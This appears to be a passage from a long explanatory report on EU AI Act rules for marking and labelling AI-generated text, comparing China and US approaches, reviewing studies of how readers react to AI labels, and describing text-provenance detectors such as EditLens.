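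Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty, but deployers got no extra time for labels. Nobody has to mark older output retroactively, but the labelling duty depends on the publication date, so it covers an article that a model wrote in July and a website published in August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

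### What counts as editing

Article 50(2) exempts AI systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" and those that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations, which matters little here.

The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication through small changes to grammar, readability, quality or format, without generating anything new. Editing stops being standard when it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The test for a substantial alteration uses the same three criteria, and the result depends on the case.

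The examples are more useful than the definitions. Providers don't have to mark spelling and grammar corrections, minor stylistic polishing, transcripts of conversations or AI translations. They do have to mark summaries, as well as paraphrases and rewriting that go beyond minor correction.

The exceptions apply to each output separately, so a chatbot that both drafts and proofreads needs to mark only its drafts. Text can count as synthetic even if only part of it comes from AI, and the guidelines set no minimum share. If the resident writes five paragraphs about the footbridge and a chatbot adds a sixth, the combined text qualifies.

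Some output is outside Article 50(2) altogether. Source code is the largest category, including any comments that form part of it, because its purpose is to run on a computer. Single words, image captions and messages that pass only between machines are also out of scope, as are some internal company technical documents that only a limited group of professionals can see.

Polishing is the hardest of the five uses to classify. The chatbot's version of the resident's letter replaced "nobody at the council can say when it will open again" with "the council has yet to offer a reopening date", which changed the style but kept the meaning. Under the general test, a material change of style alone puts an edit outside the exception. But the guidelines' example of rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning", which could mean that all three have to change.

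The stricter reading has more support because the Commission exempts polishing only when it does not change the style. Most people who ask a chatbot to make a letter read better want a different style, so most of the resulting letters probably need a mark.

Translation is exempt even though the model chooses every word. The Commission doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that a translation preserves what the Act calls the semantics of the input. The test for translation, then, is whose content it is, regardless of the wording, although for polishing the wording can matter even when the content stays the same. A literary translator might object that translation changes style too.

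### Someone who answers for the text

The duty to label is much narrower than the duty to mark. It covers only text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Published means available to a fairly large, open-ended group of readers, so private letters and internal company documents don't count. The rule also excludes novels, most advertising, and news summaries that a chatbot writes for one user. Matters of public interest can be local, and the guidelines give the example of an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision.

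Even then, the deployer can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the European Commission, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, and must at least check the facts. A spelling correction, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must publish their contact details.

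The exception also depends on when the review happens. If an editor checks and approves an article and a sub-editor then has Claude rewrite its second half, the exception no longer applies, because the article changed substantively after the review. It then needs a label unless someone reviews it again. A late spelling correction would not remove the exception.

The resident probably has no duty to label anything. She isn't a deployer, because she is writing about her daughter's walk to school and not for work. A newspaper that only prints what she sends isn't one either, because it had no say in how she used the chatbot. Even if a chatbot wrote the whole letter and made up the daughter, the paper could print it without a label and not break Article 50(4).

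Under the law, therefore, AI involvement largely stops mattering if somebody takes responsibility for the text. That makes some sense when nearly all text involves AI. Suppose AI was used in 950 of 1,000 articles, and 100 of those 950 went unreviewed. Labeling every article that involved AI would give readers an average of 0.29 bits of information per article. Labeling only the unreviewed ones would give them an average of 0.47 bits, about something they have more reason to care about.

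That calculation assumes that publishers are honest about which articles they reviewed, and the rules make this hard to check. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to help show that they comply. Signatories that aren't already subject to media regulation must name the person or organisation responsible and describe their review procedures, but they don't have to record individual reviews. The first draft asked for the date of each review, an approval reference and file identifiers, but the second draft dropped all three, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley.

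A regulator could still catch the worst cases with arithmetic. If a website publishes 500 AI articles a day and employs two editors who each work eight hours, they have less than two minutes per article, which isn't enough to check the facts. A site that publishes 20 a day without reading them would be much harder to catch.

Text may lack a label because a person wrote it, because a model wrote it and an editor checked it, because it is advertising, or because the person who posted it isn't a deployer. Readers who treat unlabelled text as human writing will often be wrong even if every publisher obeys the law.

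### How the Code lost its two categories

An earlier version of the Code would have given readers more information about how much AI was involved. The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in December 2025, required deployers to sort the content they had to label into two categories:

- Fully AI-generated content was content that the system produced on its own, for example from a prompt, without authentic material by a person.
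- AI-assisted content mixed human and AI work. For text, it covered cases where the system "substantially impacts the content", such as rewriting or summarising what a person wrote.

Under these definitions, the fully drafted footbridge letter belonged in the first category. The summary belonged in the second, and the polished version probably did too. The spelling correction belonged in neither. The draft didn't mention translation. An icon would have shown the category, and a planned interactive version would have shown readers exactly what AI had generated or changed.

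The first draft would also have required providers to record every human and AI step in a text's history, wherever technically possible. For plain text, which can't securely hold metadata, they would have had to offer a signed certificate linking the output to their system.

Three months later, the second draft "completely removed" the two categories, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), which presents the new version as simpler, more flexible and less burdensome. Only an optional line of text remained, such as "Generated with AI" or "Manipulated with AI".

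Outsiders explained the change in different ways. Cooley thought that classifying everything would have been a significant and continuing burden for deployers. *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, in the newsletter aicentral, suggested that the drafters had tried and failed to define the scheme's most important boundary, then removed it. It pointed out that a journalist who has a model restructure a paragraph and an agency that has one write a whole press release are both using generative AI, and that the new draft gave them no criterion for telling the two cases apart. That was a fair complaint in March 2026. The examples in the July guidelines resolved part of it, but they mostly concern whether providers must mark a text and don't address degrees of AI involvement.

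In the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the experts who led the work explain that they made elements that went beyond the Act's obligations voluntary. They don't name the two categories, but the explanation fits, because Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a text is "artificially generated or manipulated" and doesn't ask them to say which.

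Other parts of the Code changed in the same way. The first draft placed duties on companies that supply AI models to other businesses, but the final version only encourages them to act. *Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that this matches Article 50, which applies to AI systems and not to the models inside them. The categories probably disappeared mainly because they lacked a legal basis, though they would have been hard to defend anyway because they were difficult to define.

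The final Code, published on 10 June 2026, brought the distinction back as an option. Its annex contains three free icons, which read "AI generated", "AI modified" and just "AI". Signatories must use the letters "AI" or an equivalent, and the Code encourages them to add "generated" or "modified", whichever applies. The European Commission tested designs on people in several EU countries and found that designs with explicit wording were significantly more noticeable and clear. Respondents said the wording made the nature of the content less ambiguous. The Commission has promised to publish the method and findings.

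"Modified" still covers a wide range, from one rewritten paragraph to a text that keeps little of its original wording. A publisher may label just the part of an article that came from AI, and a task force will look into an interactive layer with more detail. Providers can choose whether their detection tools report what proportion of a text came from their system and where it appears. The Code suggests giving fuller results only to some users, to avoid confusing the general public.

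Recording a text's history has also become optional. Providers can record the type of operation their system performed, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that nobody has to keep a full provenance chain. The signed certificate for plain text was voluntary in the Code's second draft and does not appear in the final version.

The icons will also appear on few texts. A publisher that reviews its articles does not have to use either one, so its readers will rarely learn from an icon whether AI wrote an article or only revised it.

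### The five uses side by side

The table applies the rules to a newspaper whose staff use a chatbot on an article about the footbridge. It assumes that the chatbot's provider marks text as the model generates it and that the results are longer than 200 tokens.

| What the staff ask for | Must the provider mark it? | Does a model-level watermark appear? | Does the reader see a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
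| Spelling correction | No | Hardly at all | No |
| Polishing | Yes, if it materially changes style, meaning or intent | Yes, in the reworded parts | Only if nobody reviewed it |
| Translation | No | Yes, throughout | Only if nobody reviewed it |
| Summary | Yes | Yes, throughout | Only if nobody reviewed it |
| Full drafting | Yes | Yes, throughout | Only if nobody reviewed it |

The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) observes that spelling correction is both exempt under the law and only faintly watermarked, for unrelated reasons. The Commission exempts it because it changes so little, and the watermark is faint because the model is mostly copying. The second half of the headline is therefore hardly true, as the article goes on to explain.

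The Next Web also sees a contradiction in letting a watermarked, wholly AI-written article reach readers without a label. This makes more sense given that the label is meant for every reader and the watermark for people who choose to check. But a fact-checker who finds a watermark in an unlabelled article might conclude that the newspaper hid its use of AI, even if an editor had reviewed every line and the paper had met every legal requirement.

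The mismatch between the law and the watermark is greatest for translation, which the provider has no duty to mark even though the watermark is in every sentence. Suppose an office sends 1,000 long documents through a chatbot, 500 for proofreading, 200 for translation and 300 for summaries or drafts. If a detector finds the watermark in 95% of the translations, summaries and drafts and in 1% of the proofread documents, it will flag 480. The provider had no duty to mark 195 of these, so about two in five flags don't show whether the text is synthetic in the legal sense. The detector can't separate those 195 from the rest. Under the guidelines, detection tools should report whether content is AI-generated or manipulated, but a tool that reports this for a translation is labeling text that the Commission exempts from marking.

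The two halves of Article 50 also treat translation differently. Article 50(4) has no exception for standard editing. The Commission lists an AI-supported translation of a human-written article, checked by a person, among the texts that need no label because of human review, which implies that an unchecked translation does need one. If a newspaper runs a reporter's article through a chatbot and posts the Polish version without anyone reading it, the newspaper has to label the translation, but the chatbot's provider doesn't have to mark it.

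Sometimes the law requires a mark that a watermark can't provide. Summaries must be marked, but the one-sentence summary of the footbridge letter is about 27 tokens long, and the Code exempts "very short text" (under 200 tokens) from watermarking. If the chatbot provides the summary in a Word document or a PDF, signed metadata can mark it instead, because the Code requires such metadata in any format that can hold it. If the summary appears in a chat window, it will usually have no mark.

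### Could a provider mark only what the law covers?

People usually defend marking everything by arguing that a provider can't see how people will use its output. That is right for the duty to label, and it is one reason the duty falls on the deployer. When a model writes an article, nobody yet knows whether it will appear on a news site, in a novel or in a private email, or whether an editor will check it.

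The defence is weaker for the exceptions in Article 50(2), because they depend on how the output compares with the input, and the provider has both. If a user pastes in 600 words and gets them back with nine corrections, software could easily recognise this as proofreading. A request to translate a text is usually just as easy to recognise. The watermark can't distinguish a translation from a draft, as The Next Web says, but the provider could decide for each request whether to apply it.

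A better defence is that exempting translations would create a loophole. Someone could have Claude draft an essay in English, translate it into Polish and then translate it back. If translations carried no mark, those two ordinary requests would remove the watermark. The Code lists such "translation cycles" among the typical operations that marks should survive as far as is technically feasible, so a provider that left translations unmarked would be working against it. The Code also encourages companies to watermark at the level of the model, where the software that picks each word has no information about the purpose of the request. A business that builds a translation app on such a model will produce marked translations whether or not it needs to.

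Marking translations is therefore reasonable, and nothing in Article 50 forbids marking more than the law requires. But it disadvantages people who use AI only to translate, because a detector gives the same result for their text as for text written entirely by a model. To reduce this problem for files, providers could record in the signed metadata that the operation was a translation. For plain text, a provider could use a second key for requests it recognises as translations, so that its detector could show which key matched. Testing for a second key would add some false alarms, and some people would disguise their drafts as translations to get the milder result.

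### China and the United States

China's rules for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, have no exception like the European one for standard editing. They require visible labels on text from services such as chatbots and writing tools, and hidden labels in file metadata. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but must then accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

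The Chinese measures include a signal graded by the strength of the evidence that AI was used. A platform that finds a hidden label in a file must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user declares AI use, it says that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it says that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. The notices don't show how much AI contributed to the text, so a proofread essay and a fully generated one could carry the same notice. The Cyberspace Administration, the main regulator, has since acted against accounts that post AI content without a label.

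In the United States, the Copyright Office examined human contribution for a different purpose, to decide who owns the result. It concluded in a January 2025 report that a writer who uses AI as a tool keeps copyright in her own expression. She can also protect her creative selection or arrangement of AI output and her creative changes to it. With current technology, prompts alone don't give her enough control over the wording for copyright in the output. Under 2023 guidance, anyone registering a work must disclose AI-generated content that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim.

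Under this test the resident owns the spelling-corrected letter in full. She owns nothing in the letter a chatbot drafted from her one-line instruction, even if many neighbours sign it. Translation again falls in between. Her original letter keeps its copyright, and she probably owns any of her expression that survives in the Polish version, but the model's Polish wording probably belongs to nobody. An American writer may therefore have only a partial claim to text that European providers need not mark.

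American courts have since confirmed that a work with no human author can't be copyrighted. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of an image, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Because Thaler had claimed no human author, the case didn't settle how much a person has to contribute.

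## What readers infer from an AI label

Readers have to work out for themselves what an AI label implies about a text. Someone who sees "AI-generated" above an article about the footbridge may expect more errors, or may think less of the writer for taking a shortcut, and could be right about one and wrong about the other. Researchers usually study these inferences by giving different groups the same text under different labels, so that any difference in the answers comes from the label.

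### Accurate text under an AI label

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. The label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false.

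A British experiment from mid-2024 gives a good estimate of this penalty for a whole news article. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale, about 4% of the range. They were also less interested in learning more about the policy, but no less likely to support it.

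Effects on belief are larger for images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025) found that warning labels lowered belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. Believing the claim less is often the right response to a fake photograph, because the picture is the evidence for the event. Text is different, because a sentence saying a footbridge is closed is just as true if a model wrote it.

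The news studies disagree more than these results suggest. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies of how audiences judge AI involvement in news. The table counts studies by the direction of their result for AI compared with human authorship, leaving out those that didn't report it clearly enough.

| What people judged | AI better | No difference | Mixed | AI worse |
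|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility (28 studies) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Trust (15 studies) | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Counts like these can miss a small effect. The median study had about 336 participants. With two equal groups and ratings that typically varied by about one point, a study of that size would detect a penalty as small as the British one only about three times in ten. But a small penalty that applied everywhere would almost never produce six results in AI's favour, so the effect probably varies with the subject and the wording.

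Persuasion seems to depend even less on the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled the message as written by an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave it no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels did not significantly change that increase, how accurate people judged the message to be, or how willing they were to share it.

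Of the people told that AI had written the message, 94.6% believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the message's ten-point effect by about two points, but not much more. The word "expert" in the label may have helped, since the British label named only ChatGPT.

AI labels may not protect people from misleading text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports that misleading claims about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed them to a person or to AI. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label on social media posts about science raised the credibility of misinformation and lowered trust in correct information. One experiment of that size is weak evidence for such an odd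 pattern, but there is no obvious reason why a label that doesn't indicate accuracy would help readers judge it.

### Judging the writer

Readers judge people who use AI more harshly than the resulting text. In *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, Rae (2024) showed participants human-written news, travel, health and joke texts, and credited each to a person, a person with AI assistance or an AI. The credit did not affect what they thought of the content. But participants felt more negatively about the creator, and were less satisfied, when they thought AI had been involved.

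Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested whether people who disclose using AI are trusted less, in tasks ranging from communications to art. Disclosure consistently reduced trust across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) attributes the loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy and adds that it occurred whether or not participants had already suspected AI use.

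Not disclosing AI use is also risky. Writing for the University of Arizona, the researchers say their findings suggest people lose even more trust if someone exposes their AI use later. A writer who discloses therefore accepts a certain loss of trust to avoid a larger, uncertain one, which is less worthwhile when exposure is less likely.

Readers also rate creative writing lower when they believe that an AI model wrote it or helped to write it, according to 16 experiments with 27,491 participants reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Michigan Ross, the business school of one of the researchers, gives the average fall as 6.2%. Ratings fell because participants saw the work as less authentic. Readers may reasonably care about a poem's authenticity even if every word is the same.

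### "AI-assisted" and degrees of help

People distinguish light AI help from heavy help when they are told how much was used. In a survey of 1,100 professionals by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, participants read versions of a supervisor's congratulatory email described as written with low, medium or high AI assistance. Asianet Newsable's *Study Shows Using AI in Workplace Emails Can Damage Trust* reports that 83% considered the supervisor sincere when AI had helped lightly, compared with 40% to 52% when it had helped a lot. The share who called the message professional fell from 95% to about 70%. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, trust in managers was already at risk at medium levels of help.

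A congratulatory message is a severe test because much of its value lies in somebody having bothered to write it. News is less personal, and the amount of detail in the disclosure may matter more there than the amount of AI used. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people short political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Some articles carried no disclosure, and some carried a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." Others carried a paragraph listing the steps AI had performed, with a statement that a human editor had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

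Only the detailed version lowered trust scores and subscriptions. Readers checked sources more often after the one-line version and most often after the detailed one, even though they believed each check used up a limited supply of tokens. The degree of AI involvement made little difference to trust scores, but heavy involvement often led to more checking and fewer subscriptions.

That result is hard to reconcile with the review by Licenji and Hoxha, who found scepticism more likely when a disclosure implied full automation without human oversight. The detailed paragraphs in the Dutch experiment described human oversight and still reduced trust, though a sample of 40 is too small to settle the matter. Perhaps reading a long paragraph about AI before the article, as the researchers asked participants to do, made AI seem more important than it was.

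If the newspaper labeled the footbridge letter "AI-generated" because a chatbot had corrected three spellings, many readers would assume the chatbot had written it all. The penalty would then result from a false belief created by the label. "AI-assisted" would avoid that error, but it would also cover the polished version, so readers couldn't tell from the label which of the two they were reading.

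### What happens to unlabelled text

The idea that labels on some items lend credibility to the rest comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found that people then believed the headlines without warnings slightly more, which they called the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, convert the first experiment's results to a scale from 0 to 1. Warnings lowered belief in the flagged headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in the others by 0.011. The effect persists when readers are given an explanation of the labelling policy, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*.

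Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.057.

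If 50 posts in a feed of 1,000 carry labels, the small rises for the 950 unlabeled posts add up to about four times the larger falls for the 50 labeled ones. That assumes the rise is as big when labels are rare, which the experiment didn't test.

Two other projects give mixed support. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also lowered belief in posts whose claims were true. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. It attributes this to two effects cancelling out, since labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general.

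None of these experiments put AI labels on text. They also leave open whether the inference is a mistake, which depends on how many AI items carry labels. In the German experiment, half the posts involved AI. Someone who knew that and saw three labels among the 12 posts should have lowered their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled post involved AI from 50% to 33%. By that calculation, the participants reacted too little, since their ratings moved by only two points out of 100.

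American newspapers are at the other extreme. At the rates that Russell and colleagues found, 1,000 articles include 91 written with some use of AI, and about 3 of those carry a disclosure. The absence of a disclosure therefore lowers the chance that AI was involved only from 9.1% to 8.8%.

Labels for genuine content could counter the effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that when Pennycook's team also marked some headlines as verified, the unmarked ones no longer gained credibility. The essayist Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries that such marks would create false confidence in the content that carries them.

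### Do people stop noticing?

There is no direct evidence that readers tire of AI labels on text. Most label experiments show each person one text, or a handful in one sitting, and Licenji and Hoxha warn that such results may not hold when people see labels repeatedly. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI spreads.

The closest evidence is about pictures in news articles. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. Participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Interest in the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower among those who believed they had seen an AI image, even when the photograph was real. A label that people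 forget within minutes can't do much good. Participants saw only one article, so the poor recall wasn't caused by fatigue from seeing many labels.

Studies of warnings in other fields suggest that people often dismiss warnings they see constantly, though how often depends on the warning. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions and allergies. In the studies reviewed in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings and found that people clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing.

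The comparison between medical alerts and AI labels has limits in both directions. Many alerts don't matter for the patient at hand, so a doctor who overrides one may have read it and made a sound decision. An AI label should be easier to overlook, because it doesn't interrupt readers or require a click to dismiss.

Labels could also lose their effect on readers who notice every one. That would fit the Airbnb experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which an AI attribution lowered trust only when participants saw a mix of profiles attributed to AI and to humans. Similarly, in a study by Wang and colleagues, the label lowered perceived accuracy less among the half of participants who had first read a short text about how AI increasingly produces news articles.

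If AI labels stop affecting people's judgements in a few years, readers may still be looking at them. They may have sensibly concluded that a label on everything is no reason to prefer one text to another.

### When polish stopped predicting quality

Before chatbots, good prose was a fairly reliable sign of effort. Two studies examined how this changed on Freelancer.com, a freelancing site where workers apply for jobs with a price and a short written proposal.

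Galdin and Silbert, in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each worker's proposal matched the job advertised. Before chatbots spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on a site where most bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Workers who sent more tailored proposals had spent more time on them and were more likely to finish the job successfully. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker completed the job.

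The researchers then simulated a market in which written proposals give no information about ability. Workers in the top fifth by ability got 19% fewer jobs, and those in the bottom fifth got 14% more. Reputation and other visible facts about a worker could not make up for the lost information, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability estimated from proposals. The simulation removes all of the information in proposals, so these figures are upper limits for the effect of a partial loss.

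In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye studied an AI writing tool that the site launched in April 2023 for workers on certain paid plans. Workers used the tool for 16.8% of cover letters, and it made those letters much better tailored. The correlation between tailoring and employer replies fell by 52%. Employers gave more weight to workers' past reviews instead, which favours established workers over newcomers. The study found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, but it ended five months after the launch.

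Employers could not see who had used the tool, so tailoring lost value even in letters written without it. A truthful label would have helped the workers who wrote their own. But it would have missed any use of GPT-4, which workers could also use, and it would not have distinguished between people who used the tool very differently. Most workers submitted the tool's draft with little or no change. Among letters written with the tool, an extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of a job offer, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate.

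In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and used publication in a journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without detected AI help, but a worse chance among papers with it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern.

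The reversal may be partly an effect of the method. Kusumegi and colleagues detected AI use from the wording of abstracts, and they acknowledge that this almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit what AI gives them. The papers counted as AI-assisted therefore lean towards those whose authors changed little, and such authors may be less careful in general. Reviewers who dislike chatbot style could also have marked these papers down. Either way, the study supports the conclusion that sophisticated prose in a visibly AI-assisted paper is no reason to expect good science, but the reversal doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average than others.

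A sound response to an AI label is therefore to stop crediting the writer for polish. Readers need separate evidence to doubt the facts, just as they do when a watermark is detected. The experiments suggest that people do roughly the reverse of what would be useful, because they rate accurate articles as slightly less accurate but find misleading messages as persuasive as before.

### Labels on nearly everything

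Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 letters, 950 of which involved AI, and 90% of the writers who used AI say so. Then 855 letters carry a label and 145 don't. Of those 145, 95 also involved AI and 50 were written without it. An unlabelled letter is therefore still more likely than not to be AI-assisted, and any trust that readers give to unlabelled letters mostly benefits writers who used AI without saying so.

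The penalty for labelled letters might persist even in a set where 85% are labelled, because the set still includes unlabelled letters. If it does, writers gain by dropping the label, which makes the unlabelled group even less reliable. If the penalty disappears, an honest label doesn't hurt the writer, but readers learn almost nothing from it.

A narrower label could stay useful for longer. "Nobody checked this article" or "a chatbot supplied facts that the writer did not" would apply to fewer texts and would give readers a good reason to be careful.

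### A right to know

Some people would want AI labels even if every experiment showed that the labels misled readers. They think people who give a text their attention and trust are entitled to know how it was produced. About two-thirds of participants in the study by Prajod and colleagues preferred the detailed disclosures, which also lowered trust. Gallegos and colleagues found that their labels did not change participants' views on policy, but note that labels may still help people decide what to read.

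The argument is strongest when the reader cares about the person more than the information. Someone congratulated by her manager wants to know whether he thought about her. She can value a clumsy note he wrote himself above an elegant one he didn't without misjudging the quality of either. But she can't tell from a close reading whether he wrote it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) concludes that readers can't detect AI involvement unaided, and that when AI adds new material, a post can seem more credible although nobody has verified anything.

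The main objection to a right to know is that it can harm writers who did nothing wrong. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting AI, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. If much of that gain comes from help with English, a label that lowers trust would do the most harm to the people for whom AI removed an unfair disadvantage. Many journals already hide authors' names from reviewers for a similar reason. The names are accurate and reviewers might want them, but they invite conclusions that have little to do with the work.

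That comparison suggests that a right to know depends on whether the fact bears on the reader's decision. An editor who prints the footbridge letter has good reason to ask whether a model invented the daughter, but little reason to ask whether it corrected the spelling of "February". The case for disclosure also depends on the reader ending up with a true belief. An "AI-generated" label on the corrected letter would lead many readers to conclude, wrongly, that no resident had written it.

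## Measuring how much of a text came from AI

"AI-assisted" can mean anything from a corrected spelling to a rewritten letter, so readers would learn more from knowing how much of the text came from AI. If nobody recorded how the text was written, that share has to be estimated from the finished text. A classifier can estimate it from style, and a company that holds a watermark key can estimate how many of the words carry its watermark.

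### Light polish and the older classifiers

Yes-or-no classifiers performed poorly on human writing that a model had only lightly edited. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 human texts in six genres and had five models polish each one to eleven degrees. The instructions ranged from "extremely minor" polishing to changing 75% of the words. They discarded versions that had drifted too far from the original meaning, then ran the remaining texts, about 14,700, through twelve classifiers.

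Most of the classifiers flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched originals. GLTR, an early statistical tool, flagged 7% of the originals but 41% of the same texts after extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. Among commercial products, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts after extremely minor polishing by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, while Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero 65%.

More AI polishing often made little difference to whether a detector flagged a text. One classifier flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 10.1% of texts when the model was instructed to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was instructed to change 75%. A flag from these tools therefore gave almost no information about how much AI had helped.

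Detectors flagged text polished by Llama-2 more often than text polished by a newer model given the same request. Saha and Feizi call this a bias that could penalise a student for using an older chatbot. But part of the gap probably arises because Llama-2 seems to have changed the texts more than the instructions asked. In one half of the experiment, only 744 of its 1,200 texts passed the check on meaning, compared with 1,152 of GPT-4o's.

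*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes the same confusion in Arabic, and warns that counts of AI articles on company blogs may include human-written articles that a model polished.

### EditLens

EditLens gives a text a score from 0, for no AI editing, to 1, for text that AI wrote entirely. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, describe how they built it:

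1. They collected human reviews, stories, educational web pages and news articles from before chatbots.
2. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts, drawing on 303 instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to adding vivid detail. The models also wrote a new text to match each original, as an example of full generation.
3. They measured how far each edited version had moved from its original and converted the distance into an amount of editing between 0 and 1.
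4. They trained a language model to predict that amount from the edited version alone.

The score's meaning depends on the distance measure, and the researchers tried two. Cosine distance relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Soft n-grams checks whether each short phrase in the edited version has a phrase of similar meaning in the original, and measures the amount of editing as the share of phrases without a match.

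Both measures need cut-offs. A cosine distance of 0.03 or less counts as 0, because a new comma or a corrected typo still leaves a human text. A distance of 0.15 or more counts as 1, because that value best separated the heaviest edits from newly generated texts. Between the two:

amount of editing = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

A distance of 0.06 therefore gives an amount of 0.25.

To check the measures against human judgement, the researchers showed three people 100 originals, each with two edited versions, and asked which version contained more AI editing. Agreement among the three people and the cosine measure was decent but not high, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both versions had to be within 15 words of the original's length, so the check left out summaries and expansions, where people might disagree most about the amount of AI editing.

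The best version of EditLens adapts an open Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. It estimates the probability that a text belongs in each of four bands of editing, then averages the bands' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. A text with a 50% chance of being in the lowest band (midpoint 0.125) and a 50% chance of being in the next (0.375) scores 0.25.

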